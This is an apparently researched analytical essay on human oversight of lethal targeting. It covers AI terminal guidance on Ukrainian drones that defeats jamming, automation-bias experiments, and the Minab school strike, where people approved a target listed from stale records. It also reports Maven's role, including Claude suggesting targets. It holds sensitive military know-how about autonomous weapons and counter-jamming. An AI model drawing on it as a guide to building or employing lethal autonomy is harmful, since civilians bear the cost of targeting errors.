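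Having a person steer the drone by radio caused the larger loss. Enemy jamming made 31% of the team's sorties fail. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning made another 3% fail, and interference from other drones at least 3% more.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, explains that a jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting a strong signal on the drone's frequency. Portable jammers protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so the pilot often loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings can also cut the link. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

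Ukrainian companies responded with software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed, confirms it and locks on. The drone's computer then tracks the target on camera and steers towards it. In combat it can usually lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside the range of a portable jammer. The pilot can still make small corrections after lock-on, but the drone continues towards the target on its own if the link is lost.

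A person has still chosen the target, so under the American definitions the drone is normally a semi-autonomous weapon. But at 100 kilometres an hour it needs 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and if someone walks out of a house in that time, the pilot may have no way to call off the attack.

This kind of guidance has spread quickly. In 2024, Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly 2 million built. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones began to get it on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that can hit supply convoys roughly 150 miles behind the contested zone. Axe thinks the guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range strike drones also switch from manual to automatic control for the final approach (Euromaidan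 Press, 2026).

Another solution is to steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control until the end because there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable can snag, and it makes the drone heavier and harder to fly. The Kyiv Independent reported that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. It also found that Ukraine relied on cables far less than Russia did, so the National Guard may not be typical.

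Jamming also affects weapons that nobody controls after firing. Excalibur artillery shells steer themselves by satellite navigation. Russian jamming cut their accuracy from 70% to 6% during Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping the MilTech War*. Air defence can also depend on a communications link. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported that failures of a satellite internet service put Ukraine's recent gains against Russian drones at risk.

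### Hit rates with and without guidance

The best-known figures on guidance come from people who use it or sell it, and few of them are measurements.

| Drones | Hit or success rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jajcay's team, piloted by hand | 43% of sorties | One member's count |
| Small, cheap drones piloted by hand | 10–15% usually, 30–50% with highly skilled pilots | Operators' estimates in CSIS interviews |
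| Drones with automatic guidance | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Estimates by soldiers and companies in CSIS interviews |
| Bumblebee, with automatic guidance | Over 70% | Maker's sales pamphlet |

DroneXL (2026) traced the Bumblebee figure to the pamphlet. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded the company that makes the drone. At least one good anecdote favours the Bumblebee. A report in the AI Incident Database describes one that stayed aimed at a warehouse in Borysivka without its pilot's help and hit the outside wall, after piloted drones had missed. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any of the Russian soldiers there.

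Jajcay's numbers allow a rough test of the claim that guidance makes success three to four times as likely. His team hit its target in 43% of sorties and lost 31% to enemy jamming, so it succeeded in about 62% of the sorties that jamming didn't bring down. If software had saved every drone lost to jamming, and those drones had done as well as the others, the overall hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62%, a large gain but well short of a threefold one. Software can also correct a pilot's mistakes, which might raise the rate further, and novices probably gain more than Jajcay's team would have.

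Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. If Jajcay includes the missions his team declined because of weather, faults or interference, its success rate falls to between 20% and 30%. CSIS's interviewees counted a guided drone as successful if it struck within a "reasonable" distance, which usually means hitting a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. A fair comparison would require sending guided and unguided drones against similar targets on the same days and counting every attempt.

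Even a smaller improvement would help stop targets from escaping. At a 15% success rate, a drone crew needs an average of nearly seven drones per success. Flying them one after another, at 15 minutes each, takes an average of 100 minutes, and a howitzer crew can easily pack up and leave in that time. At a 75% success rate, the average falls to 20 minutes. The faster attack helps soldiers under fire from that howitzer, even though a person still chooses the target.

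### Crews within the enemy's reach

A pilot who flies a drone by radio has to work fairly near the target, often within 10 kilometres of the drone, and the signals can reveal the crew's position. Russia specialises in hunting these crews. prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, citing the Financial Times, describes a Russian unit called Rubicon, which has about 5,000 fighters and uses radio reconnaissance to find operators up to 10 kilometres from the front. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that Russian forces attack pilots with artillery, glide bombs and cable-guided drones. They aim to push the surviving pilots back, which shortens the reach of Ukraine's drones and leaves fewer of them watching the front.

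Russian forces kept hunting Ukrainian drone operators in 2026, according to Ukrainian military reports from January and February cited by the Institute for the Study of War. A deputy commander told the Kyiv Independent that Russian tactics opposite him changed within two or three days when elite drone units arrived that spring. Ukraine keeps most details of its casualties secret, so it is hard to say how many drone operators have died.

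These deaths result from human piloting, but not necessarily from human judgement. A commander can approve a strike from a bunker far behind the front if the video gets through. Automatic guidance for the last kilometre still leaves the crew in danger, because someone has to launch the drone and fly it most of the way. Longer range and remote launching would do more to protect crews, whether or not a person approves each target.

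Human control also limits how many drones a unit can use. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets units fly three to eight drones together, whereas a single drone attack normally takes three to six people. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute the small size of these groups to unreliable communications, crowded networks, higher costs and the difficulty of using AI in combat that changes quickly. If the groups grow, approving targets could become the main limit. One person who spends 10 seconds on each of 100 targets needs almost 17 minutes. Ten people could do it in 100 seconds, but Ukraine is short of soldiers and wants to replace people with machines wherever it can.

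### Why a person still chooses the target

Kostiuk and colleagues found in February 2026 that Ukraine still left lethal decisions to people despite these costs. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew drones by hand to the target, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* found that AI still could not fully replace the operator. Janes, citing the Russian state news agency Tass, quoted a Russian security source as saying that most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia followed pre-programmed routes, but that some of those sent against high-value targets stayed under active control.

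Some of the reasons for wanting a human check are practical. Sensors fail in bad weather, software loses fast or camouflaged vehicles, and the enemy keeps inventing new decoys. Developers can't always predict what a trained model will do in a situation that is new to it. A drone that attacks the wrong thing also wastes a weapon and may kill Ukrainian soldiers, so even a commander who cares only about winning has reason to want a human check. Other reasons are legal and ethical. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Kostiuk and colleagues argue that a person must stay accountable because no law makes a machine responsible.

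The practical reasons could weaken as the technology improves, and some companies are working towards that. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, described to CSIS a plan in which a pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The company also imagines sentry drones that guard a trench and take off on their own to ram incoming attack drones. As in ship defence, there would be only seconds to react.

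### Whether restraint cost soldiers' lives in Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan is a broader test of whether holding fire gets more soldiers killed. It can show what happens when commanders tell troops to hold back more often. It can't show the downsides of requiring human judgement, because people were already deciding when to fire.

On 2 July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who led the NATO force in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive telling leaders to limit air strikes and similar force against homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still use such force in self-defence if they had no other option. McChrystal accepted that restraint would put soldiers at some risk, but argued that turning the population against them would put them at far greater risk.

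The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 828 civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Civilian deaths in air strikes fell from 552 to 359 and then 171. American military deaths rose from about 155 a year to about 500 over those years, but the number of American troops roughly tripled, so deaths per soldier rose much less. Many of the troops were also moving into Taliban strongholds, so these figures alone don't show that civilians' lives were saved at soldiers' expense. Roadside bombs caused a large share of the American deaths, and looser rules on air strikes would have prevented few of those.

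The Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Sarah Sewall of Harvard and the military analyst Larry Lewis led for the US military in 2010, drew on military records and interviews. It found no clear sign that reducing civilian casualties had led to more casualties among American and allied troops. This is useful evidence against a simple trade-off between soldiers' lives and civilians'. But the full study is classified, so outsiders can't check how well it separated the effects of the directive from those of the troop increase. Restraint could also have been disastrous in a few battles without noticeably changing the average.

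Waiting for officers to approve fire support may have contributed to deaths in the battle of Ganjgal. On 8 September 2009, Taliban fighters ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops outside a village in eastern Afghanistan. The advisers called repeatedly for artillery and air support, but officers at a command post refused or delayed it. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds, along with several Afghans. A reporter with them wrote that the officers had cited new rules on civilian casualties. The military's investigation mainly blamed negligent leadership at the command post. Both explanations could be true, since a cautious officer may apply a rule more strictly than its author intended. When General David Petraeus replaced General Stanley McChrystal as commander in Afghanistan in 2010, he kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but barred subordinates from adding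 restrictions without his approval.

### Attacks that follow civilian deaths

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) more directly tested McChrystal's argument that civilian deaths endanger soldiers. It used NATO records of about 4,000 civilian casualties between January 2009 and March 2010 to compare districts that had similar trends in violence before some of them suffered civilian casualties. In a district of average size, a typical incident caused by NATO forces, with two civilian casualties, led to about six additional violent incidents over the next six weeks.

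The increase lasted for weeks, which fits angry people joining the insurgents better than a brief loss of tip-offs. Casualties elsewhere in the country had no such effect, so local experience seems to have mattered more than propaganda.

The matching can't rule out that NATO forces harmed civilians in districts where they were about to fight harder anyway, which the earlier trend would not show. The same study found no similar long-run effect in Iraq. *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) did find that insurgent attacks there increased in the week after coalition forces killed civilians, and decreased after insurgents did.

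Lyall (2014), in *Bombing to Lose?*, gives a different explanation for why insurgent attacks increase after air strikes. He compared bombed and unbombed places in Afghanistan, using records of nearly 23,000 air strikes and low passes meant only to frighten. Insurgent attacks rose for at least 90 days after a strike, but civilian casualties explained little of the increase. Lyall thinks insurgents were trying to show that they were still strong. If he is right, a human check that prevented only mistaken strikes would do little to reduce later attacks, while bombing less often might do more.

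If Condra and colleagues are right, a wrongful strike also leads to deaths among the force's own soldiers. If each of the six extra incidents has a one in twenty chance of killing a soldier, the strike leads to an average of 0.3 soldier deaths, in addition to the civilians it kills. In the checkpoint example, firing could kill an innocent driver and holding fire could let four soldiers die. Adding the 0.3 deaths would raise the firing threshold from 0.2 to about 0.25. The guards at the checkpoint would bear the extra risk of waiting, but the soldiers saved might be on a patrol that passes through the district a month later.

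## How many errors a human check catches

If a mistaken strike also provokes attacks on soldiers, a human check that prevents the strike protects them as well as civilians. But the reviewer has to recognise which strikes are mistaken and refuse them. In the example of 1,000 objects, the careful reviewer refused 70% of the software's false flags and the careless one refused 5%. Those rates were invented, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how soldiers respond to targeting advice.

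### What a reviewer needs

A human check protects civilians only if the reviewer's errors differ from the software's. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 harmless vehicles as rocket launchers, and the reviewer, working alone, would mistake one harmless vehicle in ten for a launcher. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer will stop about 90 of the 100 strikes. But if both rely on the same blurred picture, the reviewer will often make the same mistakes as the software, and might stop only 40. Testing the reviewer on ordinary vehicles would not reveal the problem, because the flagged ones are a small and unusually confusing group.

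The reviewer needs information that the software did not use, such as a second camera angle, a call to a nearby unit or an up-to-date list of clinics. An analyst's report that a building is a barracks adds nothing if the analyst got the idea from the software's label.

The reviewer also needs time to look at the other evidence and enough skill to understand it. Someone who has never seen a grain truck from above may not recognise one even in ten minutes. The reviewer must be free to refuse, too. If officers must justify every refusal in writing but never have to justify an approval, they will probably approve some strikes they doubt.

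A reviewer with all of these advantages can still give the machine's advice too much weight or too little. Accepting the advice when other available evidence contradicts it is called automation bias, and rejecting it more often than its accuracy warrants is called algorithm aversion.

### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of automation bias from two experiments in which 558 people played drone operators. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which kind it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

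The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. The instructions also reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Nobody told them that the robot's advice was random or whether their earlier answers had been right.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and accuracy fell to 53.8%. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. The robot disagreed in only half the trials, so overall accuracy fell less, to roughly 63%.

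The published figures imply that participants abandoned about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones, so they were not simply obeying. If they had abandoned both equally often, their accuracy after a disagreement would have fallen to about 46%. They also held to their answers more firmly when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, which would save some lives. But a human check is a poor safeguard if people abandon about half of their correct judgements.

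The second experiment, with the other 423 people, varied how human the robot looked. Participants trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one, and again usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them.

Holbrook and colleagues gave lay people a memory test and did not intend it to resemble real target identification, where an analyst can usually look at the picture again. The result is therefore best read as a warning about reviewers who are unsure and cannot check.

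### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect.

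People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people with a little knowledge tend to overestimate how much they understand.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

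Those percentages include rounds in which the AI's advice was right and could not mislead anyone. For wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimated a rate of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Because the estimates already adjust for practice scores, the remaining gap suggests that skill is not the whole explanation.

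Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons about AI may have helped, but they can't prove it, because cadets differ from other students in many ways and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. Most cadets also haven't had to make such a decision while tired and with lives at stake.

The same study reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are hard to interpret as a measure of algorithm aversion. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so if 44.4% is a share of all rounds, the cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that it can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

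### Soldiers who ignored or distrusted the machine

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, came closer to real conditions. Its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

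Press reports had suggested the opposite, that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender within seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Soldiers may also behave more carefully in a study than on a busy shift. Reluctance to strike also doesn't make a reviewer accurate, because one who refuses extra strikes at random will spare some enemy gun crews as well as some civilians.

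An Australian experiment found that advice made little difference either way. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports tests on trainee officers, 54 in a first round and 27 in a second. The trainees watched 20-second films through a simulated gunsight and had to shoot or hold fire. In the films, a person came into view near friendly troops and took out either a weapon or something harmless, a camera in one set of films and a phone in the other. Some films had labels imitating the output of image-recognition software, and half of those labels were wrong.

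The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred them for the second round. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference. With only 27 people in that round, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

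Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. In the clear films, trainees were right 96.1% of the time when holding fire was correct and 68.9% of the time when shooting was correct. But the researchers' own statistical model suggests the opposite. For the films with the unusually shaped camera, it estimates that the chance of a correct decision was about 94% when the person held a rifle and 32% when the person held the camera.

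The two sets of figures are consistent if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, rather than the share of harmless people who were spared. If so, the trainees shot about 42% of the harmless people in the clear films and about 53% of those in the blurred ones. They were therefore too quick to shoot, at least at someone holding a strange camera, and correct labels did not noticeably help them.

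They were also overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and a confident reviewer has little reason to ask for another picture.

### What each bias does to civilians and soldiers

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can each lead to the deaths of civilians or soldiers, depending on what the machine advised.

| | Machine advises a strike | Machine advises holding fire, or raises no alert |
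|---|---|---|
| Person accepts wrong advice (automation bias) | Wrongful strike | Missed threat |
| Person rejects correct advice (algorithm aversion) | Missed threat | Wrongful strike |

Kahn and colleagues attribute the USS Vincennes's wrongful strike to algorithm aversion. They overstate the evidence when they write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified an airliner, but the system's data did show that the plane was climbing.

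When software only proposes strikes and a person can refuse them, automation bias leads people to approve wrongful strikes, and algorithm aversion leads them to refuse strikes on real threats. If the person also relies on the software to detect threats, automation bias can cause missed threats too, because nobody checks what the software didn't flag. None of the aircraft experiments measured these unflagged misses, since participants never had a chance to act on their own when the software flagged nothing.

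The experiments suggest very different estimates of how many errors a human check catches. A reviewer who would stop 90 of 100 wrongful strikes when deciding alone would stop only about 42 if they gave up correct judgements as often as participants in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment did. West Point cadets who were right at first gave way to wrong advice in roughly one case in ten, and at that rate the reviewer would stop about 81. These tasks were too artificial to predict how a real targeting staff would perform, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the reviewer and the working conditions.

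### Why the experiments disagree

The main difference is probably whether people could check the advice for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image, and they never found out that the robot had made mistakes. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100 on average, and those who changed their minds had been less confident than those who did not. The Australian trainees could watch the person on the screen and see when a label was wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, which was sensible given that half the labels were wrong.

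The comparison between cadets and the public suggests that training may matter too. But the Australian trainees also had military training and still shot people who were carrying cameras. Training people to resist a machine's bad advice does not necessarily make their own judgement good.

When lives are at stake, people seem more cautious about advice to kill than about advice to spare. The Israeli personnel were most sceptical when civilians were in danger, and Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to abandon a judgement that the people in the image were civilians. The aircraft experiments could not show this difference because nobody had to decide whether to fire. The Australian labels named what was on the screen without recommending a shot, so trainees could ignore them without feeling they were refusing an instruction.

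Explanations also affected how much the Israeli personnel trusted the machine. Participants in the aircraft experiments received a recommendation and a sentence about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, but no reasons they could examine.

Another problem with applying these results to war is that in every experiment except the Israeli one, the advice was wrong about half the time by design. Real targeting software should be right much more often, and a good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An officer who has seen 300 correct recommendations may check the next one less closely than a cadet does in the tenth round of an experiment.

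### Approval at speed

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps make. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they were concerned AI was playing a larger part in identifying targets while leaving people less time to intervene. The hearing followed a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in which people had approved the target.

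The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Human Rights Watch had already made a similar argument in a briefing for United Nations talks, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warning that time pressure and automation bias can degrade human judgement.

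The witnesses' warning is plausible, but testimony can't show how often reviewers fail. The experiments support part of the warning, since many of Holbrook's participants approved strikes they had first judged against. The cadets' results show that people can also resist bad advice, even with only seconds to decide.

The time a reviewer has for each target depends on staffing as well as on the speed of the software. Kahn and colleagues report that, with the Maven system, 20 people in an American corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If 20 people divide 1,000 proposed targets among themselves over a 12-hour shift, each target gets 14.4 minutes of one person's attention, assuming no breaks. If a proper review takes an hour, the force needs at least 84 people or must consider fewer targets.

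A force could use the time software saves for more careful reviews. Just Security, a law and policy site, accepts that AI might help reduce civilian harm, but warns that making more decisions faster leaves less time to estimate civilian casualties. In *minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that an operator could meet the Pentagon's requirement for human judgement by authorising a recommendation after only scanning it.

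A human check can also make people feel safer without improving the decision. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes a non-military experiment in which participants could adjust recommendations before making a prediction. This option made them more willing to use an algorithm and more confident in their predictions, but their changes made the predictions less accurate on average. They were also less likely to adjust an algorithm's advice than nearly identical advice from a person.

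### Designs that may improve checking

Showing reviewers the reasons for a recommendation has the most direct military evidence behind it, from the Israeli experiments. Reducing reviewers' aversion to the advice helps only if they accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, particularly among people who know little about AI. A display reading "launcher, 94%" gives a reviewer much less to check than one that marks the supposed launch tube and shows how old the picture is.

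Telling people how well a system has been tested also affects how they use it. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public responded about equally to both descriptions. But the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets gained nothing from trusting it more. In a real unit, a test record would help only if it came from conditions like those of the current fight, because a system that performed well in a desert might do badly in a city.

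Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should stop the machine's label from influencing their first look at the picture. Participants in Holbrook's study and in the aircraft experiments answered first, but neither group of researchers compared this with showing the advice first. Holbrook's participants still changed their minds most of the time, so recording a first answer is not enough by itself. It would at least let commanders see how often reviewers abandon their own judgement.

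A 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and check it for themselves. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July would make such checks mandatory in targeting. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not itself use AI.

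None of these targeting experiments tested such a rule. It should catch more errors than a second look at the same image, but it would take longer. A source without AI could also be out of date, or could have supplied the data that caused the software's error. A military could measure the benefit by including targets it knows to be harmless in a training exercise and counting how many its reviewers refuse with and without the second source. The exercise should also include real targets, because a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

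## The Minab school strike, where humans approved the target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The missiles were almost certainly American Tomahawks, which fly to coordinates that people give them. Military staff had put the building on a target list using records that still described it as part of a naval base, and commanders approved the strike.

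### The morning of the strike

Air strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International UK. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the next hour. When staff at the school heard that Tehran was being bombed, they phoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15, Iran's state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The governor of the province said the missiles hit at 10:45, when many pupils were still waiting for a lift home.

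Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles in quick succession, with the second hitting a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first strike. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the school itself.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites Minab's prosecutor for the lowest figure, 156. Airwars, a London research group, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168. The figure of at least 175 comes from a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in March. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable because it is based on names, but Iran shut down the internet that day and never published a list of victims.

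The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump said months later, "I don't think it was us." There is strong evidence that it was. No other country in the war is known to fire Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

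### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, it became a separate site with its own fence and three public entrances. The watchtowers came down, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also had a web presence for years. The Guard still used the buildings next door, which were lawful targets.

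An introduction to Boothby (2026), *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military site. Iran may well deserve blame for that, but its choice doesn't explain why American staff failed to notice a school that had been there for about ten years.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the Pentagon's main target database, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to produce coordinates without checking it against current images.

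Several checks could have stopped the error before the strike. Most of what is known about them comes from a Los Angeles Times report, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. That report appears to contain Bloomberg's reporting, because the Defense Intelligence Agency gave its response to Bloomberg.

| Check | What reportedly happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
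| An analyst's look at the site in 2019 | The analyst noted the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Los Angeles Times; an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account |
| Repeated reviews of the building | Nobody updated the database | Los Angeles Times |
| Satellite pictures used for the strike | They were seven years old | The New York Times |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | It is unclear whether anyone asked for it | Los Angeles Times |
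| Legal review | Lawyers working from the same label would not have found the error | Just Security's inference from US doctrine |
| Commander's decision | A person approved the strike | US doctrine, and the Pentagon's statement that human commanders make these decisions |

The age of the pictures is a weaker explanation than it first appears. A seven-year-old picture dates from about 2019, at least three years after the school had separated from the base. If both reports are right, the fence and the sports field were already visible, and an analyst spotted the changes that year. The label was older than the picture, and a reviewer who trusted it could have taken the sports field for part of the naval base, since naval bases can have sports fields too.

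Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison.

The databases made this kind of mistake likely. The main one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The danger was already familiar from 1999, when an outdated map reportedly contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

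A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but vetting would have helped only if the vetters had looked beyond the database entry, for example by finding the 2019 note or opening a public map.

Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), citing CNN, reported that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an interest in the story. If the CNN report is correct, the people approving targets would have had reason to doubt the records and failed to act on it, even if nobody had told them about this school.

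### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main decision-support system for targeting, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

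AI's role in the Minab strike is less clear. Earlier press reports said that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered tool. Unnamed sources told Semafor that people were to blame, and officials have called an AI error unlikely.

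Maven could have contributed to the mistaken strike without making an error itself. If it imported the Defense Intelligence Agency's label and displayed it alongside fresh data from other sources, an officer might have assumed somebody had recently checked the label. Just Security warns that software can give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

### Three explanations

The best-supported explanation is that the data was stale and people failed to check it. Public satellite pictures show the conversion, and the Government Accountability Office's criticism is public. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the programme that became Maven, said on the record that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. But the specific failures, including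 the 2019 note, are known only through press reports, unnamed officials and an unpublished inquiry.

Critics of the military's use of AI put more weight on speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder warned of underfunded oversight of lethal decisions. The pace is well documented, but no published document connects it to the strike on the school. The average also doesn't show how long staff spent reviewing each target. The school building had been in the same place for years, so planners could have examined it weeks before the war. Speed might still have mattered if staff had to prepare so many targets beforehand that they stopped opening the old files.

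Some former officials blame cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff. Wes Bryant, who worked in the affected office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which were already known to be out of date. An unnamed former official blamed the cuts more directly. The label had been wrong for years before the cuts, so they can't have caused the error, but they may have removed a chance to correct it.

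These explanations fit together fairly well. The stale entry explains how the school got on the list, while haste and missing staff might explain why it stayed there. Without the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, it is hard to say how much each contributed. The military opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but in July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been delayed. The findings were still unpublished in late September.

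### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile and damage from the attack on the base next door.

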